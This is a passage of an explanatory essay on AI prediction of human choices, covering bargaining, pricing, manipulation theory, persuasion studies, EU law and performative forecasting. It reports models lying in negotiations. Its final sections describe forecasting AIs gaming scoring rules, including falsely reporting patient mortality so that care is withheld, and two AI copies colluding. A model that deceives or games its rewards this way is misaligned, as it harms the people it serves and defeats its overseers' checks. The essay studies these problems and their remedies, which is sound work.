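Prediction may not explain these results. Each side's preferences were private, and Zhu and colleagues did not vary how much GPT-5 knew about its opponent. Dishonesty may have contributed to AI models' bargaining power. When different models negotiated with one another, those that lied more than their opponents took slightly larger shares. Models often lied more when haggling over a price, where claims about costs and rival offers are hard to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate, for instance, was 50.4% in price haggling and 23.3% in negotiations with several issues.

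More capable models don't always bargain for a larger share. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested AI buyers and sellers in a simulated supply chain. When there was more money to divide, the strongest model's share as a buyer stayed fairly stable, while two smaller models took more. The study concludes that a company using a more capable model as its buyer may get a more balanced deal rather than a better one.

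Better inference can also increase the players' combined gains. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, two language models, and Bayesian agents, which are programs that revise their estimates using the rules of probability. In a trading game with several players, the Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80% of the largest possible combined gain. People and GPT-4o achieved 54% to 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved less.

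People may bargain harder when they think they are dealing with a machine. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), human players who faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI offered the first an average of 3.3 points and the second 2.4. AI players also favoured the opponent labelled human, and the gap showed little sign of changing over ten rounds. An AI that predicts people well might therefore need some of that advantage to offset their reluctance to share with it.

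### Prices based on predicted willingness to pay

A seller that sets a price and refuses to haggle is playing an ultimatum game. To take most of the gains, it has to know the most that the customer will pay. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested whether a seller could learn this limit from a conversation with a customer's AI shopping assistant. The assistants shopped for headphones for imaginary consumers whose limits ranged from $50 to $500. Some assistants received a description of the consumer, such as "a consultant who often takes long flights", but no budget. Others received an exact budget and strict instructions to keep it secret. Another AI then read each conversation and estimated the consumer's limit.

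| What the assistant knew | Rise in the estimate for each extra $100 the consumer would pay | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the consumer | $100 | $48 |
| A secret budget | $21 | $92 |

The descriptions revealed far more than the secret budgets did. The assistant asked questions and weighed prices as such a consumer would. Removing every reference to her job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversation barely helped, since the estimate still rose by $93 for each extra $100. Telling the assistant to be discreet therefore wouldn't solve the problem. Alavi and Nozari suggest passing requests through an intermediary that hides who the customer is, though this would make the service less personal.

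Real customers might be harder to read than these imaginary ones, whom the researchers designed to have clearly different budgets. With an average error of $48, a seller that charged exactly its estimate would also lose the sale whenever the estimate was too high, so it would have to charge less and leave the customer some of the gains.

A large enough risk of higher prices can outweigh the benefits of sharing data. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants could give an AI three private facts in return for a product basket worth 35 coins instead of 20. If their data leaked, a bargaining algorithm would charge them 130 coins for a product instead of 100. Someone sure to buy at either price would gain 15 coins from sharing and lose 30 if the data leaked, so sharing would pay on average only if the chance of a leak was below 50%. The researchers fixed the 30-coin increase in advance,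 so the experiment doesn't measure how much a real seller would charge.

The most a customer would pay can also differ from what a product is worth to her. Suppose headphones are worth $300 to her and cost the seller $100, but she will not pay more than $150 for any pair. A seller that predicts only how much she values them will ask for nearly $300 and lose the sale. A seller that predicts her decision will charge $150, unless it has committed to refusing customers like her. She can honestly tell the seller that $150 is her limit, and the seller has more reason to believe her if it predicts her well.

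## Whether accurate prediction makes influence manipulative

A seller that can predict a customer's decision can use that prediction to choose what to tell her as well as what to charge her. If it can predict how she will respond to each true statement it might make, it may get the decision it wants without lying.

Suppose an AI can predict with 99% accuracy how a particular person will respond to anything a doctor or seller might say to her.

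- A patient is refusing an operation that would save her sight, because she dreads a long stay in hospital. The AI finds that she will agree if the doctor tells her that most patients go home the same day.
- A customer is hesitating over a $1,200 exercise bike that she would hardly ever use. The AI finds that she will buy it if the seller tells her that only two are left.

Both sentences are true. Most people would probably say that the seller manipulates the customer but the doctor does not manipulate the patient. If they are right, accurate prediction is not enough to make influence manipulative, since the AI is equally accurate in both cases.

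### Four accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily notice. The patient and the customer hear every word, and each knows what the other party wants. Neither knows that an AI picked the sentence out of hundreds because it predicted that this one would work on her. If hiding that fact is enough to make influence manipulative, the doctor and the seller are both manipulating. On this account, prediction gives people something to hide but is not manipulative in itself. Susser and colleagues also think hidden influence is more worrying the more closely it targets an individual's weaknesses.

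Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation need not be hidden, since guilt trips are manipulative even though their victims usually notice them. He adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, a seller's tactics would not be manipulative when the customer saw through them, and victims who could have noticed the manipulation would seem partly to blame.

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant. The doctor corrects an exaggerated fear, so he does not manipulate. The seller manipulates the customer by drawing her attention away from whether she would use the bike, even though the belief she forms about the stock is true. The AI's accuracy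 doesn't change either judgment, but a seller who knows from its prediction that the sentence will work by making the customer panic can't claim to have merely passed on information.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that nagging and peer pressure are difficult for Noggle's original account to explain, because neither has to cause a faulty belief or emotion. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover pressure that leads people to act against their own better judgement.

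Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals to her any reasons she has for doing so. The test is whether he would have used the method even if it had revealed no reasons. A doctor who would have said anything that worked therefore manipulates his patient, even though what he said was true, relevant and good for her. He would not be manipulating her if he had used the AI only to find out which of her real reasons she had overlooked.

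An AI that ranks sentences purely by how likely they are to succeed is careless in Klenk's sense, whether its predictions are right 60% or 99% of the time. Klenk accepts that much ordinary selling and much of what parents do with small children are manipulative on this definition, but he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong.

Other philosophers define manipulation by its relation to reasoning. If manipulation had to bypass reasoning altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, neither the doctor nor the seller would be manipulative. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, on which people manipulate someone by deceiving them or playing on a supposed weakness, is more useful here. The seller plays on the customer's fear of missing out. Prediction matters more on this account than on the others because it is hard to exploit a weakness without knowing about it. But a doctor who knows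 that percentages frighten a patient can use that knowledge to explain the risk in a way the patient can think about calmly.

| Account | Doctor | Seller | What prediction adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulates if the selection must be open | Same | Something to hide, and closer targeting |
| Faulty mental states | Does not manipulate | Manipulates | Nothing, except knowledge of the fault |
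| Careless influence | Depends on why he chose the sentence | Manipulates if any effective sentence would have done | Nothing, unless predicted success is the only test |
| Playing on weaknesses | Does not manipulate | Manipulates | A way to find the weakness |

None of these accounts implies that accurate prediction alone makes influence manipulative. Shlomo Cohen's comes closest to making prediction matter in itself. He argued in 2025 that no definition of manipulation fits every case, and that influence is manipulative to the extent that it resembles operating a machine. Signs of this include getting into someone's head and exploiting her vulnerabilities. Claudia Mills similarly wrote that manipulators treat reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". The better an AI can predict the effect of each sentence, the better the comparison with operating a machine fits. But people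 who know each other well can often predict how the other will take advice, and that doesn't make the advice manipulative.

### Choosing among true messages

One worry, which no single message reveals, is that a predictor can search through many messages for one that will work. Suppose there are 100 true sentences about the bike, each with a 5% chance of persuading the customer. A seller who picks one at random has a 5% chance of success. If the sentences work independently, the chance that at least one would persuade her is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4%, and a perfect predictor would find any that did. Real messages overlap, so a customer who hates exercise might reject all 100. But when a person is undecided, a long enough list will often contain a message that persuades them.

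The same search might also find a true sentence that would make her walk away. If the AI could bring about either decision, her choice would depend on who was using the AI and hardly at all on the bike. One way to distinguish the two original cases is to ask what each woman would decide if she heard everything relevant and had time to consider it. The patient would probably still have the operation, but the customer probably wouldn't buy the bike.

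Sellers might reply that somebody has to choose what to say. A surgeon who mentions risk has to describe it somehow, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% fatality rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a passenger in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The two descriptions of the risk state the same fact, so a doctor who lets an AI choose between them gives the patient no extra reason to agree. On Klenk's account, even the doctor in the original example could become a manipulator this way.

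Often nobody will have intended this. An operator might tell an AI to test messages and keep whichever raise sales, and the AI might settle on messages that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation requires no intention, and others that software manipulates only in a looser sense. We could also blame designers who took too little care over how their system would influence people. That seems the most practical answer, because the designers decided what the AI would maximise.

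An aid programme could use the same method to get true reports. Suppose its AI can print one true sentence at the top of the form, and predicts that "Most applicants report truthfully" would stop this applicant from lying. It can print the sentence, forecast a true report and approve the grant. The forecast would be right partly because of what the AI printed, much as a bank's terms can make the bank's forecasts come true. The applicant would have told the truth, but the AI would no longer have to predict what she would do without its influence.

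### Agents set up by someone who foresees every act

Philosophers of free will have imagined much more thorough set-ups. They ask whether a person can be responsible for an act determined by earlier events and the laws of nature. Compatibilists think so, and incompatibilists disagree.

In Alfred Mele's example, a goddess called Diana assembles a zygote in a deterministic universe. She knows enough about the universe to deduce that the zygote will grow into a man, Ernie, who in thirty years will do a particular thing she wants. Ernie is healthy and self-controlled, and he does it after thinking it over sensibly. An incompatibilist can argue that Ernie isn't free because of how Diana made him, and that he doesn't differ in any important way from anyone else in a deterministic universe, so nobody in such a universe is free. Mele is undecided about whether Ernie is free.

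Derk Pereboom's version has four cases, which Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, sets out in full. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons after deliberating in a way that meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility:

- Neuroscientists steer his reasoning from moment to moment by pressing buttons.
- Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly.
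- His home and community trained him to reason that way when he was too young to resist.
- He had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world.

Pereboom argues that no case differs in any important way from the next, so if Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press buttons, he isn't responsible in the ordinary case either.

Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, starts with an ordinary conception instead of Diana's case. John and Mary conceive Ernie by accident, and thirty years later he does the same thing. The accident seems to have no bearing on his responsibility. Now suppose they wanted a child, and then that they also believed conceiving at that exact moment would lead to this act. Fischer sees no point at which their beliefs and intentions begin to affect Ernie's responsibility. He admits that someone who starts with Diana may reach the opposite conclusion, and calls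 the result a stalemate.

Pereboom rejects Fischer's conclusion but agrees that a scheming mind isn't essential. He thinks Plum would be no more responsible if a machine that formed by chance did the neuroscientists' work. Kearns (2011) takes this further in *Aborting the zygote argument*. He argues that if determinism alone takes away Ernie's freedom, Diana's planning adds nothing, but if her planning is part of what takes it away, we can't draw conclusions from his case about ordinary people, whom nobody planned.

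An AI that only forecasts what someone will do has done much less than Diana, so its foresight gives no new reason to doubt that the person acts freely. An AI that chooses each reply in a conversation by predicting how the person will react is closer to the neuroscientists who control Plum by pressing buttons. According to Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer thinks Plum can be responsible if the neuroscientists only designed him, but not if they control him directly. The AI's control would be weaker than theirs, since it would supply sentences and leave the reasoning to the person.

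These arguments concern whether a person is responsible for what she does when someone has set her up to do it. They don't settle whether the person who set her up has wronged her. The customer may be fully responsible for buying a bike she didn't need, and the seller may still have manipulated her into buying it.

### Whether knowing the person makes persuasion stronger

In the doctor and seller examples, the predictor is assumed to be almost always right. Real AI persuaders are far less accurate, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how much knowing about their listener helps them.

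The best-known evidence that knowing about a person helps persuade them comes from online debates. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and Gallotti, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and education, and others didn't. When GPT-4 had those facts, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of the comparisons that weren't ties, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 72%. The 64.4% figure is equivalent to the widely quoted 81.2% increase in the odds of agreement, since 64.4 divided by 35.6 is about 1.81.

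That result compares GPT-4 given personal facts with people, not with GPT-4 lacking them. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with 820 participants, found that GPT-4 without personal facts had a smaller advantage over people, which could easily have been due to chance. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the facts helped.

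If they did help, participants would have had trouble noticing. In PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*, Salvi said the team found no linguistic "fingerprints" of personalisation in GPT-4's arguments. An influence that researchers can't find in the text comes close to what Susser and colleagues mean by hidden.

A much larger study found that personal information added little to persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers gave some models the person's initial view and reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included nine demographic and political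 facts.

| Change to the AI | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Choosing the reply with the best predicted effect, open models | 2.32 |
| The same, leading commercial models | 0.63 |

The models moved opinions by 8.34 points when given only a basic instruction to be persuasive, so personal information added about a twentieth to that effect. No method of using the information added more than one point.

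The last two rows test selection directly. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the AI wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, putting it level with or ahead of a much larger commercial one. Selection may have helped the commercial models less because their replies were too alike to offer much choice.

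So choosing messages by their predicted effect works, even with little knowledge of the individual. But some of the messages were untrue, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Rewarding an AI only for persuading people gives it no incentive to be truthful, unless its operator also requires it to be.

Work from 2026 leaves the question open. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that language models wrote better donation appeals than people did across levels of personalisation, so their advantage doesn't seem to depend on knowing the recipient. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that messages matched to someone's personality or values can beat generic ones, but also several large studies in which targeting added little to a strong generic message. It also describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's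 emotional style affected how much people trusted it without consistently changing how much they gave to charity.

These results provide little evidence about a superhuman predictor. A few demographic facts barely improve forecasts of what an individual will do, so an AI with only those facts can't tailor its messages very well. Personalisation might add far more if the AI could foresee each person's response.

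### What EU law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. One clause covers systems that use subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and another covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both clauses apply only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Under the first clause, the system must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.

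Neither clause mentions prediction or requires a false statement. An AI that searched for a true sentence to make someone take out a ruinous loan could therefore fall under the ban. Its accuracy might matter as evidence, because an operator whose AI had forecast the harm could hardly argue that harm was unlikely. The ban probably wouldn't apply to the bike seller, since an unwanted $1,200 purchase may not count as significant harm. The Act's preamble also says that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation, and that the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment.

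Other clauses of Article 5 do address prediction. One bans predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. Another restricts social scoring, including scores based on predicted personality characteristics, where the score leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated context. An aid programme that refused people because of their behaviour on a dating site might break that rule, even if it predicted their honesty very accurately.

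### Whether a manipulated person still owes honesty

Suppose the shop takes back only faulty bikes, and the customer finds out how the seller chose its sentence. Many philosophers hold that manipulation undermines consent, so she has a good case for cancelling the sale, and she can argue that case openly. If she claimed that the bike was faulty, she would be lying, and the manufacturer, who did nothing wrong, might have to pay.

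Her position is similar if the manipulator is the aid programme's AI. A promise to hand over her private messages may not bind her if the AI manipulated her into making it. She also has less reason to volunteer information, because a duty to be forthcoming seems to depend on the terms of a relationship, and Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates those terms. A duty not to lie is harder to escape, because people owe it even to strangers and a false report may take money from other applicants.

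Lying in self-defence has a stronger excuse. If the AI asks what worries her most so that it can find a way to pressure her, a true answer helps it. She can usually decline to answer, but if refusing would reveal the answer, a lie may be her only protection. Philosophers have made a similar case for manipulation by prisoners and other people with little power.

Her self-interested reason for honesty doesn't depend on whether the AI has treated her well. If the AI still rewards true reports and predicts with 90% accuracy, honesty remains worth $7,000 more to her than lying. But if it also uses her true reports to sell her things she doesn't want, honesty leaves her better off only while those purchases cost her less than $7,000, even if she accepts the argument for one-boxing.

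## What happens when people are told what is predicted of them

In Newcomb's problem, a person learns what the predictor expected only after choosing. An AI that chooses what to tell people could tell her its forecast beforehand, and her reaction may then make the forecast true or false.

### Announcements that come true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that nobody could publish an accurate forecast of the economy, because people would act on it and change what happened. In 1954, Herbert Simon showed that some public election forecasts can come true even though people react to them, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed the same for price forecasts. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the argument behind both results.

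Suppose an aid programme announces what share of this year's applicants will report truthfully, and people are more honest when they expect honesty from others. If the programme announces a share a, the share who actually report truthfully is:

- R(a) = 0.3 + 0.5 × a

An announcement of 50% leads to 55% honesty, and an announcement of 90% leads to 75%. Only an announcement of 60% comes true, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The programme could find this number by announcing each year the share it saw the year before. Starting from 50%, it would announce 55%, then 57.5%, halving the gap to 60% each time. A bank's scoring model can stabilise through retraining in a similar way.

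A self-confirming forecast can exist even when people react against the announcement. If R(a) is 0.9 − 0.5 × a, announcing 90% lowers honesty to 45%, but announcing 60% results in exactly 60%. Such a forecast exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the result jump. On a square graph with the announcement along the bottom and the result up the side, R is then an unbroken line from the left edge to the right, so it must meet the diagonal, where the result equals the announcement.

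Reactions to a prediction can change abruptly at a cutoff, as when a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a certain level. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if it is higher. No single forecast is accurate, but a forecaster who chooses randomly between 50% and slightly more will be right on average. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can always learn from people's responses to make forecasts that are right on average in this way. Such forecasts may still be useless, because in this example they leave the event about as uncertain as a coin toss, whereas a forecast of 0% would have reduced its chance to 1%.

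### The person who does the opposite

Suppose the AI must tell an applicant whether she will file a true report, and she always does the opposite of what it says. Any yes-or-no prediction it announces will then be wrong. If she were only inclined to be contrary, so that her chance of honesty fell steadily from 100% to 0% as the announced chance rose from 0% to 100%, the AI could correctly announce 50%.

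In "An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior" (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven described a contrary chooser who isn't told the forecast. She has the same information and calculating ability as the predictor, so she works out the forecast herself and does the opposite. Scriven concluded that nobody could predict her even in principle, however much they knew.

In 1966 David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, that Scriven had overlooked how much computing each side needs. The predictor has to work through the applicant's calculations, which include her attempt to reproduce the predictor's, while she can defy it only by working through its calculations, which include its model of her. Either might finish with enough of an advantage over the other, but Scriven assumed that both could. A superhuman AI would have a large advantage over the applicant,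 so she couldn't defy it this way.

A person can easily defy an AI's prediction if the AI tells her what it is. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, require the predictor to write down its forecast at a set time before she acts. However fast the predictor calculates, she then has time to read the forecast and do the opposite. The predictor could avoid this by waiting until she no longer had time to react, but that would hardly count as predicting her.

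### Whether this says anything about free will

Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, thought such cases revealed a kind of freedom. Suppose someone who can read the applicant's brain works out that she will lie. That forecast describes a brain that hasn't heard it. If she heard and believed it, her brain would be in a different state, and the forecast might no longer hold. MacKay argued that she therefore doesn't have to accept it, and that her choice is "logically indeterminate" until she makes it.

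Rummens and Cuypers object that MacKay's test for a true forecast is too strict. MacKay counts a forecast as true only if it would stay true whether or not the person it is about heard and believed it, but what she does may depend on what she hears. If the forecast is that she will lie, and she lies without having been told about it, the forecast was true.

Alvin Goldman suggested in 1968 that someone could read a "book of life" containing the complete and correct story of his life without making any of it false. The book's author would have to allow for each page's effect on the reader and include only predictions that were self-confirming when he read them. Rummens and Cuypers accept that such a book could exist in some possible universe, but only as a "quirky exception". Nobody could write one for a reader who always did the opposite of what he read.

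Their own explanation distinguishes a predictor inside the universe from an observer outside it. Write P for the AI's printed forecast and A for the applicant's act. The forecast is correct only if P = A, but she does the opposite of whatever the AI prints, so A = not-P. A correct forecast would therefore require P = not-P, which has no solution. More knowledge about her wouldn't help. Suppose the AI prints "true report" whenever it can't find a correct answer. An outside observer could work out that it will print this and that she will then lie. The AI could work this out too, but printing "false report" instead would still be wrong, because then she would tell the truth.

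Her act may therefore be completely determined even though the AI can't announce it correctly. She doesn't need free will to be contrary, either. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, describes a simple device that turns on a green light if someone feeds it the prediction "red", and a red light if the prediction is "green". The device and a perfect predictor can exist in the same universe, but if the device works properly and someone feeds it a prediction, that prediction will be wrong. Dorst compares this to Alan Turing's proof that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could use it to build another that did the opposite of what it predicted.

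Philosophers still disagree about what this implies for free will. Ismael's *The Paradox of Predictability* (2016) argues that even in a deterministic universe, people can be free to act against any prediction they hear. Syrakos's *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (2024) denies that the paradox supports free will. On either view, an AI can correctly predict what a person will do but be unable to tell her without making the prediction false. It could still tell somebody else or put the forecast in a sealed envelope. The aid programme could act on such a forecast if it kept it secret, but a law requiring the programme to tell applicants beforehand would make some correct forecasts impossible.

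### Whether people conform or defy

People can defy a forecast at very short notice if they have a reason to. In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues had people play a game against a computer that monitored their brain signals. Players earned points by moving, but the computer tried to detect when they were about to move and signalled them to stop. They could still cancel if the signal came at least a fifth of a second before the movement would have begun.

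Forecasts can also make people behave as predicted. In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity. Nearly half said they would. When a caller later made the request, about 31% agreed, compared with about 4% of people who had made no prediction. But these people had made the forecast themselves, and may have felt more bound by it than they would by an AI's.

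Opinion polls give voters a forecast of how everyone will vote. Some voters then move towards the leading party and others towards the one behind. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, attributes shifts towards the leader to mental shortcuts and shifts towards the party behind to concerns about fairness. Polls seem to have little effect on people who already have strong preferences.

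None of this research tested how people react when an AI tells them what it expects them to do in an ordinary choice with money at stake. Naito and Shirado's participants saw results only after choosing. An applicant might live up to a forecast that she will be honest. A forecast that she will lie might offend her into telling the truth, or it might make lying seem normal. An AI that told thousands of applicants its forecasts could soon learn which reaction was more common.

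### Seeing the full box

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the person can tell what was predicted by looking at the boxes. Both are made of glass, so before she chooses, she sees the $1,000 in the first box and whether the second holds the $1 million. The predictor put the million there if and only if it expected that she would take only the second box if she saw both full.

If the predictor instead had to forecast what she would actually do, a contrary person could always prove it wrong by taking both boxes when she saw the million and only the second box when it was empty. Forecasting what she would do if she saw the million avoids this problem. The predictor foresees that she would take both, so it leaves the second box empty. The table shows how much people with different policies win on average if the predictor is 99% accurate.

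| If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the second box only | Takes both | $990,010 |
| Takes the second box only | Takes the second box only | $990,000 |
| Takes both | Takes both | $11,000 |
| Takes both | Takes the second box only | $10,010 |

The contrary person does worst, since she usually walks away with an empty box.

When a person can see the million in the box, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) recommend taking both boxes, while functional decision theory (FDT) recommends leaving the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares think the predictor filled the box because of how her decision procedure responds to a full box. If the procedure responded by taking both, she would almost certainly be looking at an empty box. About 99 out of 100 people who would leave the $1,000 see the million, compared with about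 one out of 100 who would take both.

Critics find this hard to accept because each of those 99 people can see $1 million that nobody will take away, and could get $1,000 more by also taking the other box. In the original problem, the contents of the second box are hidden. Under FDT, each of them should decide as if taking both boxes would make the million unlikely to be there, even though they can see it. MacAskill makes the same objection with his bomb example, in which following FDT means being burned rather than losing out on $1,000.

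Defenders reply, much as Demski did about the bomb, that people who would take both boxes rarely see the million. A causal decision theorist can again treat this as a reason to become someone who leaves the $1,000, but not as a reason to leave it once the million is there. The critics' case still seems stronger here than in the original problem. Neal's simulation argument is one possible answer, since the person who sees the full box might be a conscious copy in a simulation.

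### Choosing which forecast comes true

Some people might do whatever an AI told them they would do. If it told such an applicant that she would file a true report, she would, and if it told her that she would lie, she would lie. Either forecast would come true once she heard it, so the AI can't choose between them by accuracy. An AI that wanted to keep the $10,000 could refuse her the grant after telling her that she would lie, and its forecast would still be accurate.

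*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a higher-stakes example in which a newspaper's AI publishes the chance of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In the paper's model, publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% makes that the actual chance of a run. The AI could therefore make a run unlikely or very likely without publishing an inaccurate forecast.

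The AI's choice may depend on how its developers reward it. They might use a proper scoring rule, such as penalising squared error, under which a forecaster gets its best average score by reporting the chance it really believes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that this guarantee normally assumes the forecast doesn't affect the event. The table applies squared error to the bank example.

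| Published chance of a run | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI does best by announcing that a run is certain, because this exaggeration makes people more predictable. The lender's optimal model exaggerates for the same reason. Among the three honest forecasts, the AI would avoid 60% because that forecast would make people harder to predict.

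Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Under mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-confirming unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. In their simulations, errors of more than five to ten percentage points were common. For yes-or-no events, a scoring rule can be designed to make the error as small as desired, but only by rewarding accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error as small as desired. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events, but proposes a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

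Developers can instead train the AI to match what happened after its last forecast, without rewarding it for changing what happens. In the bank example, an AI that started at 50% would gradually move to 10%, and one that started at 70% would move to 90%. Both would end up honest, and neither would have steered towards the more predictable result. But what happened to the bank would depend on which forecast the AI happened to start with.

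If people refused to go along with the worst self-confirming forecasts, they might prevent some of them, but others would come true anyway. Bank customers who expect a run, for example, have good reason to withdraw their money, even though they would all be better off if nobody did. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that such refusals would also favour forecasts that merely look good to the people reading them, who may be poor judges of the distant future.

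### When the most accurate forecast kills the most people

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it.

| Forecast | Extra care | Deaths per 100 patients | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90 | 0.58 |
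| 70% | No | 90 | 0.13 |
| Just over 70% | Yes | 20 | 0.41 |
| 90% | Yes | 20 | 0.65 |

No forecast comes true, because a forecast of 70% or lower leads to a death rate of 90%, and a higher one leads to a death rate of 20%. The best-scoring forecast is 70%, the highest the AI can give without triggering the extra care that would save 70 of every 100 patients. A forecast of 71% would save those patients but score much worse.

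The hospital could ask for two forecasts of the death rate, one with extra care and one without. The honest forecasts are 20% and 90%. If the hospital scores only the forecast for the option it chooses, the AI still scores better when patients get no extra care, because that outcome is more predictable. Its average squared error is then 0.09, compared with 0.16 when they do get it. The AI can therefore improve its score by falsely claiming that 95% would die even with extra care. The doctors then withhold the care, so nobody finds out that the claim was false.

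Hudson's solution is to make two AIs compete by subtracting each one's score from the other's. The doctors choose the option with the most favourable forecast from either AI. If one AI falsely forecasts that 95% would die with extra care, the other can gain by giving the true figure of 20%. The doctors then provide the care, and the average squared error is 0.72 for the false forecast and 0.16 for the true one. Neither AI gains by steering the doctors towards a more predictable option, because that would help its rival just as much. Hudson proves that the doctors always choose the best option in equilibrium, provided both AIs have the true probabilities. In simple experiments, this kind of training made forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned.

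The proof also assumes that each AI treats its rival's forecast as fixed. Two copies of the same AI that followed FDT might expect their forecasts to change together. Both would then expect a score of zero whether they told the truth or lied, so competition would give them no reason to be honest. A hospital would have more reason to rely on the competition if the two AIs reached their decisions in different ways.
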